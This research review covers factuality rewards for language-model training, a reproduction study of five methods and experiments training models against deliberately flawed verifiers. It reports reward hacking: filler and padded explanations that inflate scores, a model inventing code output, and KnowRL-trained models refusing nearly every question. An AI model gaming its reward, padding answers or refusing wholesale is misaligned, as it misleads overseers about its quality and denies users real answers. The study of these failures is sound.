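Suppose the list for Leon Wildes has ten facts, and an answer states six, contradicts one and omits three. Recall is 0.60 and checklist precision is 0.86. If truthfulness is 0.80, the factual reward is 0.76. An answer about immigration law in general would state none of the ten facts, so its reward would be only about 0.48 even with a truthfulness of 0.95. The checklist therefore keeps the reward for an off-topic answer low without a relevance judge. However, adding safe general claims to the end of a good answer can still increase the reward by raising the average truthfulness.

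Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different reward weights. The table gives precision, recall estimated with K = 64, and the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

| Factual reward | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate | Factory precision | Factory recall | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.685 | 0.614 | – | 0.302 | 0.239 | – |
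| Checklist only | 0.672 | 0.729 | 95.0% | 0.266 | 0.243 | 81.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.793 | 0.633 | 36.8% | 0.492 | 0.243 | 15.3% |
| All three scores | 0.704 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.350 | 0.296 | 65.5% |

The combined reward improved precision and estimated recall on both benchmarks. The checklist reward alone made the model write more, but less accurately. The truthfulness reward alone made the model more accurate but cut estimated recall on a third benchmark, LongWiki, from 0.661 to 0.369.

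The win rates, though far higher than the 54.4% at Meta, seem to mainly reflect comprehensiveness. The checklist-only model was slightly less accurate than the untrained one, yet GPT-4.1 preferred it in 95% of LongFact comparisons, despite instructions to consider factuality as well as comprehensiveness. In the main run, the average response grew from about 100 tokens to about 700.

A more telling comparison is with a reward that adds the number of claims to a FActScore precision score. Starting from a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, this simpler reward reached an F1@64 of 0.685 on LongFact, against 0.692 for the checklist method. On Factory it scored slightly higher, at 0.247 against 0.242. The checklist method led more clearly on LongWiki, and GPT-4.1 preferred its answers. But F1@64 gives filler full credit, so it can't measure whether the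 added claims are relevant, which is the main advantage one would expect from a checklist. Scoring both models against independent lists of facts, such as those in FactRBench, would be a fairer test.

The method's practical advantage is speed. When run in parallel, it computes the reward in 2.0 seconds per answer, compared with 10.9 for VeriScore on the same hardware, and it needs no searches during training. The checklists and scoring models only have to be prepared once, which takes about 20 hours.

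The saving depends on the truthfulness model, which was right about 83% of the time on a balanced test. Li and colleagues trained it only on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. For the 14-billion-parameter model, they set aside about 115,000 claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted, more than four times the number it refuted. Invented details about obscure people will often fall into this group, so the truthfulness model's training data included few examples of the errors that are hardest to catch.

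## An independent test of five factuality training methods

The groups that designed these methods also measured most of the training gains described so far. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues retrained five published methods, first in their original setups and then on one shared model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None of the five reproduced in full, and none made the shared model substantially more factual. The training runs were small, which weakens this evidence against the methods. The study's findings about measurement are stronger, because they show how much the usual scores can change when the answers stay the same.

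### What the five methods reward

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applies DPO to pairs of the model's own answers, where the preferred answer has the higher share of supported claims. It also uses pairs that reward following instructions, to keep the answers helpful.

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels an answer good if its F1@100 exceeds a threshold, and a sentence good if the verifier marks every claim in it as supported. It trains the model on both kinds of label with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which doesn't need good and bad examples to be paired.

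*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO on short questions with known answers. A correct answer gets 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The reward also includes a point for the right format, plus the share of claims in the model's reasoning that are supported.

FactGRPO is the method of Chen and colleagues at Meta, which rewards precision, detail and relevance. Precision makes up most of the reward.

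*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each short question to estimate whether the model knows the answer and whether it answers consistently. The reward is a score between −2 and +2 for this estimated "knowledge state", plus 1 if the answer is correct.

### Repeating the original experiments

The table compares the published results with those of Amatya and colleagues. Gains are in percentage points.

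| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography precision, gain over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME: helpfulness win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: F1@100, released Llama-3-8B model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign: F1@100, retrained Gemma-2B | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL: accuracy on attempted questions, released model | +2.6 | +3.7 |
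| FactGRPO: biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH: precision, gain from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Amatya and colleagues count FLAME's accuracy claim as reproduced because their version scored 54.2 on biographies, above the published 47.9. But standard training also scored higher in their test (51.6, compared with the published 42.3), so FLAME's gain over it was only about half as large as published. Supervised training alone reached 53.9. They did not reproduce the claim that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness, since FLAME won only 37.7% of comparisons. They had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and a retired judge, and they can't tell whether the substitutes caused the difference.

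FactAlign's released model gives the clearest positive result. On 190 prompts, its responses contained 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported claims than those of its starting model. The test also evaluated the original training run rather than a smaller copy of it.

The failed retraining of FactAlign did not use general preference data, meaning better and worse answers to all kinds of requests. Huang and Chen had already found that the method needs this data, so the failure confirms a known weakness. Their model started with an F1@100 of 61.7. After one round of training, it scored 77.1 with the data and 61.3 without it. Most of the published gain came from longer answers; the number of claims doubled from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%.

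Amatya and colleagues reproduced KnowRL's result, but it is not much of an improvement. They gave the released model 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions. After training, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but refusals rose from 10% to 93% and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. A table in Ren and colleagues' own paper shows a smaller change of the same kind. On 300 questions, errors fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, so about 1.7% of the questions were answered correctly both before and after training.

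Ren and colleagues argue that learning to refuse is the purpose of the method. When they penalised refusals instead, the model became cautious at first and then learned to guess. Refusing is a sensible aim for a model that gets nearly every answer wrong, but the reward sets a strict standard for answering. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected correctness score of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which exceeds the 1 point for refusing only if p is above two thirds. A model that is right one time in fifty would therefore score best by refusing every question.

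Four of the five training runs by Amatya and colleagues ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of questions. The fifth run combined the paper's learning rate with the preparatory supervised stage, and the model's refusal rate stayed near 0.2%. The released code sets a learning rate ten times the one in the paper, so anyone who runs it unchanged is likely to get a model that refuses nearly everything.

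The model retrained with FAITH had the opposite problem and almost never refused, although it treated 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the test set. The formula in Dong and colleagues' paper may explain why. The knowledge-state score depends only on the question, so it adds the same amount to every answer to that question, and a refusal earns no more than a wrong guess. The supervised stage also teaches the model the correct answers to all training questions, even those it didn't know.

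Amatya and colleagues trained with FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and used LoRA instead of updating the whole model. Precision rose slightly, but the number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The reward hardly rose during training, so the model had learned little from it.

### One model and one set of tests

In the shared test, every method trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using LoRA. VeriScore checked 490 biographies (K = 20) and answers to 248 factual instructions from AlpacaEval (K = 19). The filtered scores give no credit for supported claims that a language model judged irrelevant to the prompt.

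| Training | Biographies: supported claims | Precision | Filtered precision | Filtered F1@20 | Instructions: precision | Filtered precision | Filtered F1@19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 | 0.618 | 0.491 | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 | 0.621 | 0.500 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 | 0.598 | 0.484 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 | 0.582 | 0.471 | 0.500 |
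| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 | 0.624 | 0.471 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.012 |

FactGRPO's filtered F1@20 on biographies was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's. This was the only statistically significant gain in the main comparison that was not an artefact, and it did not recur on the instructions. The gain may not come from the reward, because FactGRPO's unfiltered F1@20 was already 0.394 after the supervised stage alone and was 0.383 after reinforcement learning.

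FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because it wrote almost nothing. Its answers averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims, so the problem is obvious from its F1@20. Amatya and colleagues consider the test fair because the FAITH paper presents it as a general method. But Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers, and train and test only on short questions. The biography results show that FAITH doesn't transfer to long answers, but they aren't evidence about how well it gives short ones, which is the task it was designed for.

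A single score can also hide changes in how a model handles short questions. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from the untrained model's 18.1% to 21.5%, but it attempted 149 questions instead of 188 and answered 32 correctly instead of 34. FactGRPO attempted 586 questions and got 18 more right than the untrained model, but about 380 more wrong.

The largest losses were on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH, while the other three methods stayed within two points of the untrained model. FactGRPO's accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% after the supervised stage, before reinforcement learning began. More generally, the supervised stage seems to have set the length and format of the answers, and the later training changed little.

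### True claims that don't address the prompt

Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. In an earlier run without the relevance term, the model was asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision part of the reward. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

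The reward rises with the number of filler claims, even in the run that included the relevance term. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it doesn't show that training taught the model to write filler. Among the methods that produce long answers, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies (36% to 46%) contained filler, and FactGRPO is at the bottom of that range.

The untrained model also writes filler. Filtering lowered its precision on biographies by 6.8 points, compared with 4.1 for FactGRPO. On the instructions, FactGRPO lost more (15.3 points, compared with 12.7), so the comparison gives opposite results on the two sets of prompts. FactGRPO's reward also hardly rose, so the model had little chance to learn an exploit. The longer runs by Chen and colleagues are better evidence that training can encourage filler, because in those runs the judge's preference for the answers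 fell when the reward gave more weight to detail.

For all methods that wrote long answers, filtering out claims labeled irrelevant lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on instructions. These drops are probably overestimated. Two people checked a sample of the relevance labels, and where they agreed on the right label, about 99% of the claims the filter kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. The estimated share of biographies with filler may be too high for the same reason.

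A relevance filter also misses some uninformative claims. The prompt about Suarez already gives his profession, so repeating it is accurate and relevant but adds nothing. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) uses a "vacuity test" that checks each sentence against the question alone and removes those that the question already supports. This test should catch the repeated profession, but it would keep an irrelevant fact about the Shaolin Temple, which the question doesn't support. A reward would need both the relevance filter and the vacuity test to exclude both kinds of padding.

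Repeated claims need a further check because VeriScore can credit them more than once. In one biography, it gave separate credit for the claims that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was "a community leader" and "an community leader".

### Scores that move when the answers don't

F1@K depends heavily on K. For one set of biographies by the untrained model, the score was 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. Since K is usually a median over the models in a comparison, adding or removing one model can change every model's score. Amatya and colleagues kept K at 20 for biographies after adding their second FactGRPO run to the pool raised the median to 23. With K at 23, FactGRPO's gain of 0.017, the study's one apparent success, was no longer significant.

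The source of evidence matters more. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against only each person's Wikipedia article. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The order of the methods also changed, with FLAME and FactGRPO moving from slightly below the untrained model to above it. FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant, so someone who had checked only Wikipedia could reasonably have concluded that FactGRPO makes biographies more accurate.

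For the short questions, they replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. This changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%.

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the choice of K, of evidence and of judge each changed scores more than any method did. That is true of the methods' improvements but not of their losses, since FAITH, for example, lost about 25 points on TruthfulQA under one judge and 28 under the other. Changing K raises or lowers all the models' scores together and hardly affects their ranking, so it mainly distorts comparisons between papers, whereas changing the evidence can reverse the result of a single experiment.

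VeriScore's measurements also contain some noise. When it processed the same responses twice, it extracted the same list of claims both times from fewer than half of them.

Other studies have found similar disagreements between verifiers. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, labeled 28.8% of them unsupported, while a language model acting as judge labeled 11.0% unsupported. Only 8.7% of the claims received that label from both. But both verifiers had the highest rate for answers about finance, so the ranking of topics was more stable than the rates.

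*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that the share of claims judged unsupported in the same outputs rose from about 3% with a lenient verifier to between 14% and 18% with strict ones. Much of this increase came from mistakes by the strict verifiers, which recognised only a quarter of the supported claims in a human-labelled set. A higher measured error rate can therefore result from a less accurate verifier rather than less faithful text.

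### What wrong rejections do to a text

Amatya and colleagues also measured how often VeriScore was wrong. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both had judged, and VeriScore matched their shared verdict on 84% of the claims they agreed on. Within that group, 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted were correctly accepted, but only 65% of those it rejected were correctly rejected.

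The annotators could use only the evidence they were shown, and they counted a claim as unsupported if that evidence didn't settle it. The claims that the verifier wrongly rejected were therefore ones that the search results did support. Searching again, as RH-RAG does, would not necessarily help, because the verifier had misjudged evidence it already had.

A rough calculation shows how this could affect a revision loop. The untrained model's biographies contained 27.6 claims on average, of which VeriScore accepted 12.0 and rejected 15.6. If the audit's rates apply, about 11.6 of the accepted claims and 5.5 of the rejected ones are supported.

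| | Claims | Supported by VeriScore's count | Supported after correcting for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biography | 27.6 | 12.0 (43%) | 17.1 (62%) |
| After deleting every rejected claim | 12.0 | 12.0 (100%) | 11.6 (97%) |

Deleting the rejected claims makes the text very accurate but also removes about a third of the supported content. VeriScore can't detect this loss because the 12.0 claims it counts as supported all remain. It accepts about 68% of supported claims and 3% of unsupported ones, so even a section in which every claim had support would score about 68% and fail RH-RAG's 80% threshold.

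Making a model rewrite a correct statement can do more harm than deleting the statement, because the model may make it vague or replace it with a false one, as happened in the cardiology audit. In training, correct claims that are wrongly rejected lose reward. If the wrong rejections fall mostly on unusual facts or complicated sentences, training discourages the model from producing either.

The audit's numbers are approximate because they come from the clearer cases, on which both annotators agreed, and the sample mixed answers from all six models. Some of VeriScore's apparent mistakes may also have been justified. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, likewise found that an AI judge was much more reliable when it confirmed claims than when it rejected them. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and experts had called true. The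 judge was right or had found a real ambiguity in 60% of them. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. If the annotators of the biographies missed similar details, VeriScore wrongly rejects fewer claims than assumed in the calculation.

### How much the small training runs can show

The shared test could detect a gain of 0.017, so it would almost certainly have detected gains close to the published ones. It therefore rules out such gains for these training runs, but the runs differ from the originals in important ways. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, with small adapters, and acknowledge that larger models, longer training or updating all the weights could give different results. They gave FactGRPO only a tenth of its original training, so their result limits what that amount of training can achieve but does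 not refute the full method.

FLAME was at a particular disadvantage in the shared test because the 8-billion-parameter model learned from answers by the much larger Llama-2-70B, which goes against the method's main idea. Lin and colleagues had found that a model invents more when it learns from facts it doesn't already know. In their pilot study, training a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer more accurate, retrieval-assisted biographies to its own lowered its biography score from 35.7 to 23.5. Training it to prefer the better of its own biographies to the worse raised the score from 37.9 to 41.6. FLAME therefore uses the model's own answers to factual prompts in its supervised stage.

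The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also uses a different kind of baseline from the FLAME paper, in which Lin and colleagues compared their model with one they had trained themselves in the standard way. Meta had already trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct far more extensively, so there may have been less left to improve. The newer comparison is more useful for someone deciding whether to apply one of these methods to an existing chat model.

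These gains and failures may not apply to current models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Llama 3.1 was released at the start of that period.

Amatya and colleagues contacted all five research groups about differences between the papers and the released code or data. Only the FAITH group had replied by the time of writing, supplying the training data for the missing retrieval stage and confirming that FAITH's Llama-3 configuration was lost. The other groups do not seem to have responded publicly. The most useful response from the FactGRPO group would be the fully trained model, because running it through the same filtered test would show whether the other nine tenths of the training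 make a difference.

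## Training against deliberately flawed verifiers

Amatya and colleagues had to estimate VeriScore's error rate from 300 hand-labelled claims, because no program can determine for certain whether a sentence in a biography is supported. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where a program can compute the correct score for every answer. They trained models against seven flawed verifiers and also scored the same answers with the correct one, without using its scores in training. This let them measure how much a reward rose while the text got worse, and identify which flaws caused this.

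### A task with an exact score

The models explain why a security system allowed or blocked a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the destination, the user's role and any earlier violations. The system applies the first matching rule in an ordered list. Only 124,416 different requests are possible, so a program can compute the decision for every one.

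The complete table of decisions also shows the reasons for each decision. A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision regardless of the other features' values. It is minimal if no smaller subset of it is sufficient. The program lists every minimal sufficient set for each request.

In an invented example, a system blocks a file if it is going to an outside address and either contains personal data or comes from an intern. The system blocks a permanent employee from sending personal data to an outside address. The destination and the contents together are enough to determine this decision, but neither is enough alone. The third feature, the sender's role, makes no difference here, so the other two form the only minimal sufficient set.

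Precision here is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set. Recall is the share of a minimal sufficient set that the explanation cites. If there are several sets, the program uses the one the explanation covers best, since one complete set is enough to explain a decision.

| Features cited | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination and contents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
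| Destination only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Destination, contents and role | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Role only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an intern had sent the same file, the destination and the role would have formed a second minimal set, and an explanation citing all three features would have had full precision. So the same feature can be padding in one explanation and a real reason in another.

The true score is F1, minus deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. Santillana had to choose which facts an explanation of a tyre strategy should contain, but here the security rules determine the list. The score is exact only in a narrow sense, because a fixed extractor finds the features that a text mentions and the program ignores everything else. One explanation printed in the paper invokes two rules and contradicts itself about whether the system allowed the request. It still scores 0.60,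 the F1 for citing seven features when three of them matter.

### Seven flaws and a way to measure them

Each flawed verifier changes one part of the exact score. Most imitate a shortcut that people take when they build verifiers.

| Verifier | What it rewards | Selection error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 |
| Sufficiency | Citing features that together settle the decision | 0.208 |
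| Recall-only | Recall, ignoring precision | 0.132 |
| Extraction noise | The true score, after random mistakes about which features the text cites | 0.043–0.308 |
| Coarse categories | The true score, with related features treated as one | 0.030–0.048 |
| Outdated rules | The true score for a rule list with one rule missing | 0.023–0.042 |
| LLM judge | The true score, with Claude Haiku picking out the cited features | 0.090 |

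Selection error is the chance that a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. The four explanations in the invented example form six pairs. If all four state that the system blocked the file, the outcome-only verifier gives them the same score, so its selection error is 0.5. The sufficiency verifier ties only one pair, the correct explanation and the one that adds the role, so its selection error is 0.5/6, or about 0.08.

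With more features, the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers can rank a worse explanation above a better one, which is a more serious mistake than a tie. Suppose three of ten features form the only minimal set. An explanation that cites all ten has an F1 of 0.46, and one that cites only two of the right three has 0.80, but both verifiers score the first higher.

Selection error is a more useful measure here than the average size of a verifier's mistakes because GRPO compares each explanation with others in its group. Scoring every explanation 0.2 too low doesn't change the advantages, but reversing the order of two explanations makes training favour the worse one.

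Arunkumar and colleagues measured selection error on template explanations of 60 requests. The explanations included faithful ones, incomplete ones, ones that cited every feature, and ones that cited only irrelevant features. This audit needs no trained model, so it is easy to run before training. (They measured the judge separately, on requests from the rule lists used in training.) But the result depends on the explanations in the test, so an auditor has to guess what kinds of explanations a model will produce. If none of the templates had cited every feature, the sufficiency verifier would have looked much safer. The judge that rewarded invented vital signs in medical notes went uncorrected in the same way.

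Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the records of a training run cannot replace such an audit. If a verifier accepts every correct answer, it gives the same rewards whether or not any of the answers it accepts are wrong, so training produces the same records. A monitor that uses only those records must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases. More data from the same verifier doesn't help, but outside information about correctness does. In their experiments, checking only some of the answers led to fewer wrongly accepted answers and more correct ones.

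### What the models learned

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. After training on another model's example explanations, it had a true score of 0.731 on 96 requests governed by rule lists it had never trained on. In each of the 150 training steps that followed, it wrote eight explanations of one decision, and the verifier's scores determined which became more likely. Where a table cell has two values, they come from two runs.

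| Verifier used in training | Steps without a signal | Features cited by the end | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 11, 24 | 3.9, 3.8 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | 16, 4 | 3.3, 4.5 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | 26 | 4.2 | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | 9, 12 | 4.2, 5.4 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% | 0 | 3.8 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0 | 4.3, 4.5 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0 | 4.5 | 0.641 |
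| Outcome-only | 137 | 4.6 | 0.714 |
| Recall-only | 75 | 7.4 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 68, 51 | 7.5, 8.6 | 0.667, 0.639 |

The exact reward raised the true score to a mean of 0.871. With the sufficiency verifier, the true score fell to 0.667 in the first run, although the verifier's score was 0.940. The model had learned to pad its list of reasons. Once the cited features determine a decision, citing more can't change that, so citing nearly every feature is a safe way to get a high score.

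One padded explanation says that the system blocked an intern with no authentication who tried to email personal data and credentials to a public website, and it also mentions two earlier violations. Only three of the eight features it cites explain the decision. The sufficiency verifier scored it 1.00, and the exact verifier scored it 0.55. A reader might think the explanation is thorough because every detail concerns the request, which makes padding harder to spot than the similar filler claims in open-domain answers. The explanations also shrank from about 65 words to 57 in the first run, so a length check would have missed the problem.

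The recall-only verifier led to the same behaviour, giving a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692. Adding a feature can never lower recall, so any feature is worth citing if it has even a small chance of being relevant. A precision term penalises irrelevant features. If an explanation already cites the right three features, adding an irrelevant one leaves recall at 1.0 but lowers F1 to 0.86.

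Outcome-only training failed because the model stopped learning from it. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually scored 1.0, which made every advantage zero in 137 of the 150 steps. The final score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting score, so the model seems about as good at giving reasons as it was before training.

Random noise weakened the signal without removing it. At a rate of 5%, the model still improved to 0.821. At 15% and 30%, it ended below its starting score, and at 15% it did about as badly as with the sufficiency verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues call this dilution, which seems too mild a term for training that lowered the score. The optimiser's settings also matter. In an earlier version of the experiment, without a limit on update size, the 15% run collapsed to 0.083, and even one run with the exact reward fell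 to 0.401.

The LLM judge did no measurable harm in its single run. At the start of training, it gave explanations an average of 0.884 when the true score was 0.731, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the model to exploit these inflated scores. But the judge usually ranked explanations correctly, and the training method mostly uses rankings. The judge also only identified the features that a text cited, and the program calculated the score from the exact list of reasons. The result is therefore weak evidence about judges that rate a whole answer.

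### Too much credit and too little

Arunkumar and colleagues define a flawed verifier's damage as the true score reached with the exact reward minus the true score reached with the flawed one. Much of this damage is missed improvement. In the first sufficiency run, the damage was 0.204, of which 0.140 was a gain that the exact reward produced and the flawed one did not, and 0.064 was a fall from the starting score.

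They found that damage roughly followed

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that changed the model

with β equal to 1.81 for verifiers that give too much credit on average and 0.77 for those that give too little. On this basis, they conclude that over-crediting verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of ranking error reaching the model.

The last factor in the formula accounts for much of that difference. The table uses selection errors from a second audit on the training rule lists to compare verifiers that ranked explanations badly. The replication used different training software.

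| Verifier | Selection error | Steps that changed the model | Damage, original | Damage, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 55%, 66% | 0.204, 0.232 | 0.083, 0.093 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | 50% | 0.179 | 0.122 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | 100% | 0.193, 0.223 | 0.018, 0.012 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | 100% | 0.230 | 0.071, 0.068 |

In the original experiment, 15% noise had about the same selection error as the two over-crediting verifiers and did about the same total damage. The over-crediting verifiers took roughly half as many updates, so they did more damage per update. The replication supports the conclusion more directly, because the sufficiency verifier did about five times as much damage as 15% noise, and the recall-only verifier did even more.

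The likely reason is that an over-crediting verifier rewards something the model can easily do more of. Each padded explanation that gets a high reward makes padding more likely, so the next group contains more of it, and the updates keep pushing the model in the same direction. A verifier that wrongly marks down a good explanation wastes part of the signal, but its mistakes usually don't reinforce any single bad habit.

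But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of giving too little credit from the effect of random mistakes. Among the verifiers that gave too little credit, only the noisy ones, whose mistakes are random, did much damage. The outdated rules and the judge also gave too little credit in the audit, but they ranked explanations well. No verifier consistently rejected one kind of good explanation. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment on school mathematics in which random false rejections did more harm than random false acceptances.

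The direction of a verifier's bias can also be hard to measure. The audit found that the LLM judge gave too little credit to template explanations, but the judge gave too much to the model's own writing at the start of training. For a judge like this, it would be safer to repeat the audit on text from the model about to be trained.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend choosing the harsher verifier when both options are flawed. That seems reasonable if padding is the main danger, but harshness can also do harm, since a system that acts on VeriScore's wrong rejections can lose a third of its supported claims.

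### The padding model wins on F1

Arunkumar and colleagues then tested the models on 80 decisions from five real, publicly available rule sets for cloud services and similar systems. The models had trained only on artificial rules. Another language model, rather than the fixed extractor, extracted the cited features.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.728 |
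| Example explanations only | 0.701 | 0.880 | 0.746 |
| Exact reward, first run | 0.754 | 0.829 | 0.740 |
| Exact reward, second run | 0.750 | 0.804 | 0.745 |
| Sufficiency verifier | 0.702 | 0.965 | 0.779 |

The model that had learned to pad had the highest F1. The margins of error for F1 overlap, so its lead could be chance, but its recall was higher than the untrained model's by a statistically significant amount. Arunkumar and colleagues interpret the result as damage that carried over to real rules but did not show up in F1.

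Padding can also be seen as a good strategy here by the field's standard measure. The padding model was no less precise than the model it started from (0.702 against 0.701), and it found more of the relevant features. The five rule sets have only three to ten features each, or 5.6 on average, so a model that lists almost everything has few irrelevant ones to include.

That is a problem with F1 itself. Recall works slightly differently here, but by the earlier rule of half the current F1, a feature would be worth citing if its chance of being relevant were above about 37%. Someone who wants to know what to change so that a request goes through would probably prefer a shorter list. A precision term in the reward penalizes a model for citing everything, but with F1 the penalty may still be too small. Reporting precision and recall separately at least shows the trade-off between them.

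The table also shows that exact-reward training on real rules gave an F1 no higher than training on examples alone, although it had raised the score by 14 points on artificial rules. Precision was about five points higher and recall was lower. The rules and the extractor both changed, so it isn't clear which removed the gain.

### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues rebuilt the training program in different software and varied the model, the amount of preliminary training and several technical settings. They registered most of their predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed.

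The new runs reproduced the earlier pattern of results. The sufficiency verifier did harm in all ten, by more than two standard errors in seven, and the model trained with it always cited more features than one trained on the exact reward. When the setup matched the original, outcome-only rewards again gave no signal in most steps (113 of 150). Outdated rules and coarse categories again did little harm.

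Sufficiency damage was smaller in the new runs, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. For one new run, the formula fitted to the original experiment predicted damage of 0.311, but the actual damage was 0.084. The slope was still 3.2 times as steep for over-crediting verifiers as for under-crediting ones, but the uncertainty range for that ratio is 1.0 to 10.5. The audit can therefore suggest which verifiers are dangerous, but not how much damage they will do.

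Arunkumar and colleagues tested several technical explanations for the smaller damage, and none accounted for it. One other prediction held in a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, which showed almost no damage at first (0.017) but more after further preliminary training (0.087). Perhaps a model has to be fairly good at the task before it can exploit the verifier. If so, small experiments could underestimate the risk for stronger models, but the largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters, as an 8-billion-parameter model did not fit in the available memory.

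The task is also narrow, since all the damage figures come from explanations of artificial access rules with the same ten features. Training on real rules gave little information because their reasons are so simple that even the exact reward produced no signal in 85 of 150 steps. A medical note or a biography has far more facts to choose from, and nobody can list all its acceptable versions.

### Whether noisy verifiers are tolerable

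The experiment is relevant to a wider dispute about reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which is mostly about mathematics and computer programs. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results by swapping passes and failures for every answer to a random share of prompts. When they corrupted up to 20% of prompts, the final score stayed within one point of training with correct results, and at 30% it was about two points lower.

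This noise does so little harm because the average update still points in the right direction. If a group's results are reversed with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At 20%, that is 0.6 times, so the model learns more slowly. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so the model couldn't learn to rely on any of them. In the revised version of their paper, they are more careful than the title suggests and say that the results don't establish a general accuracy threshold or cover persistent biases.

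Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such biases in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and mostly still reasoned correctly, but accuracy stopped improving at about 64%, compared with 86% under a correct verifier. Once nearly every answer passes, the verifier no longer provides a training signal, as with the outcome-only verifier. When the word was "python", the model wrote code that it could not run and made up the output, and accuracy fell below 1%.

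The difference between the two words depended on how common the associated behaviour was at the start and whether it went with right or wrong answers. The verifier's error rate was a poor guide to how the model would turn out. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers close to the correct number. When Egashira and colleagues limited this to wrong answers on one side of that number, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the model ended up worse. A selection-error audit would have missed the "python" flaw unless its test answers included that word.

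Consistent false rejections mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. This supports the view that giving too much credit is the greater danger, and it covers the consistent rejections that the access-rule experiment lacked. Using a correct verifier on some steps also helped. When training had stalled, using one on every tenth step made up most of the shortfall, but preventing collapse required one on every second step.

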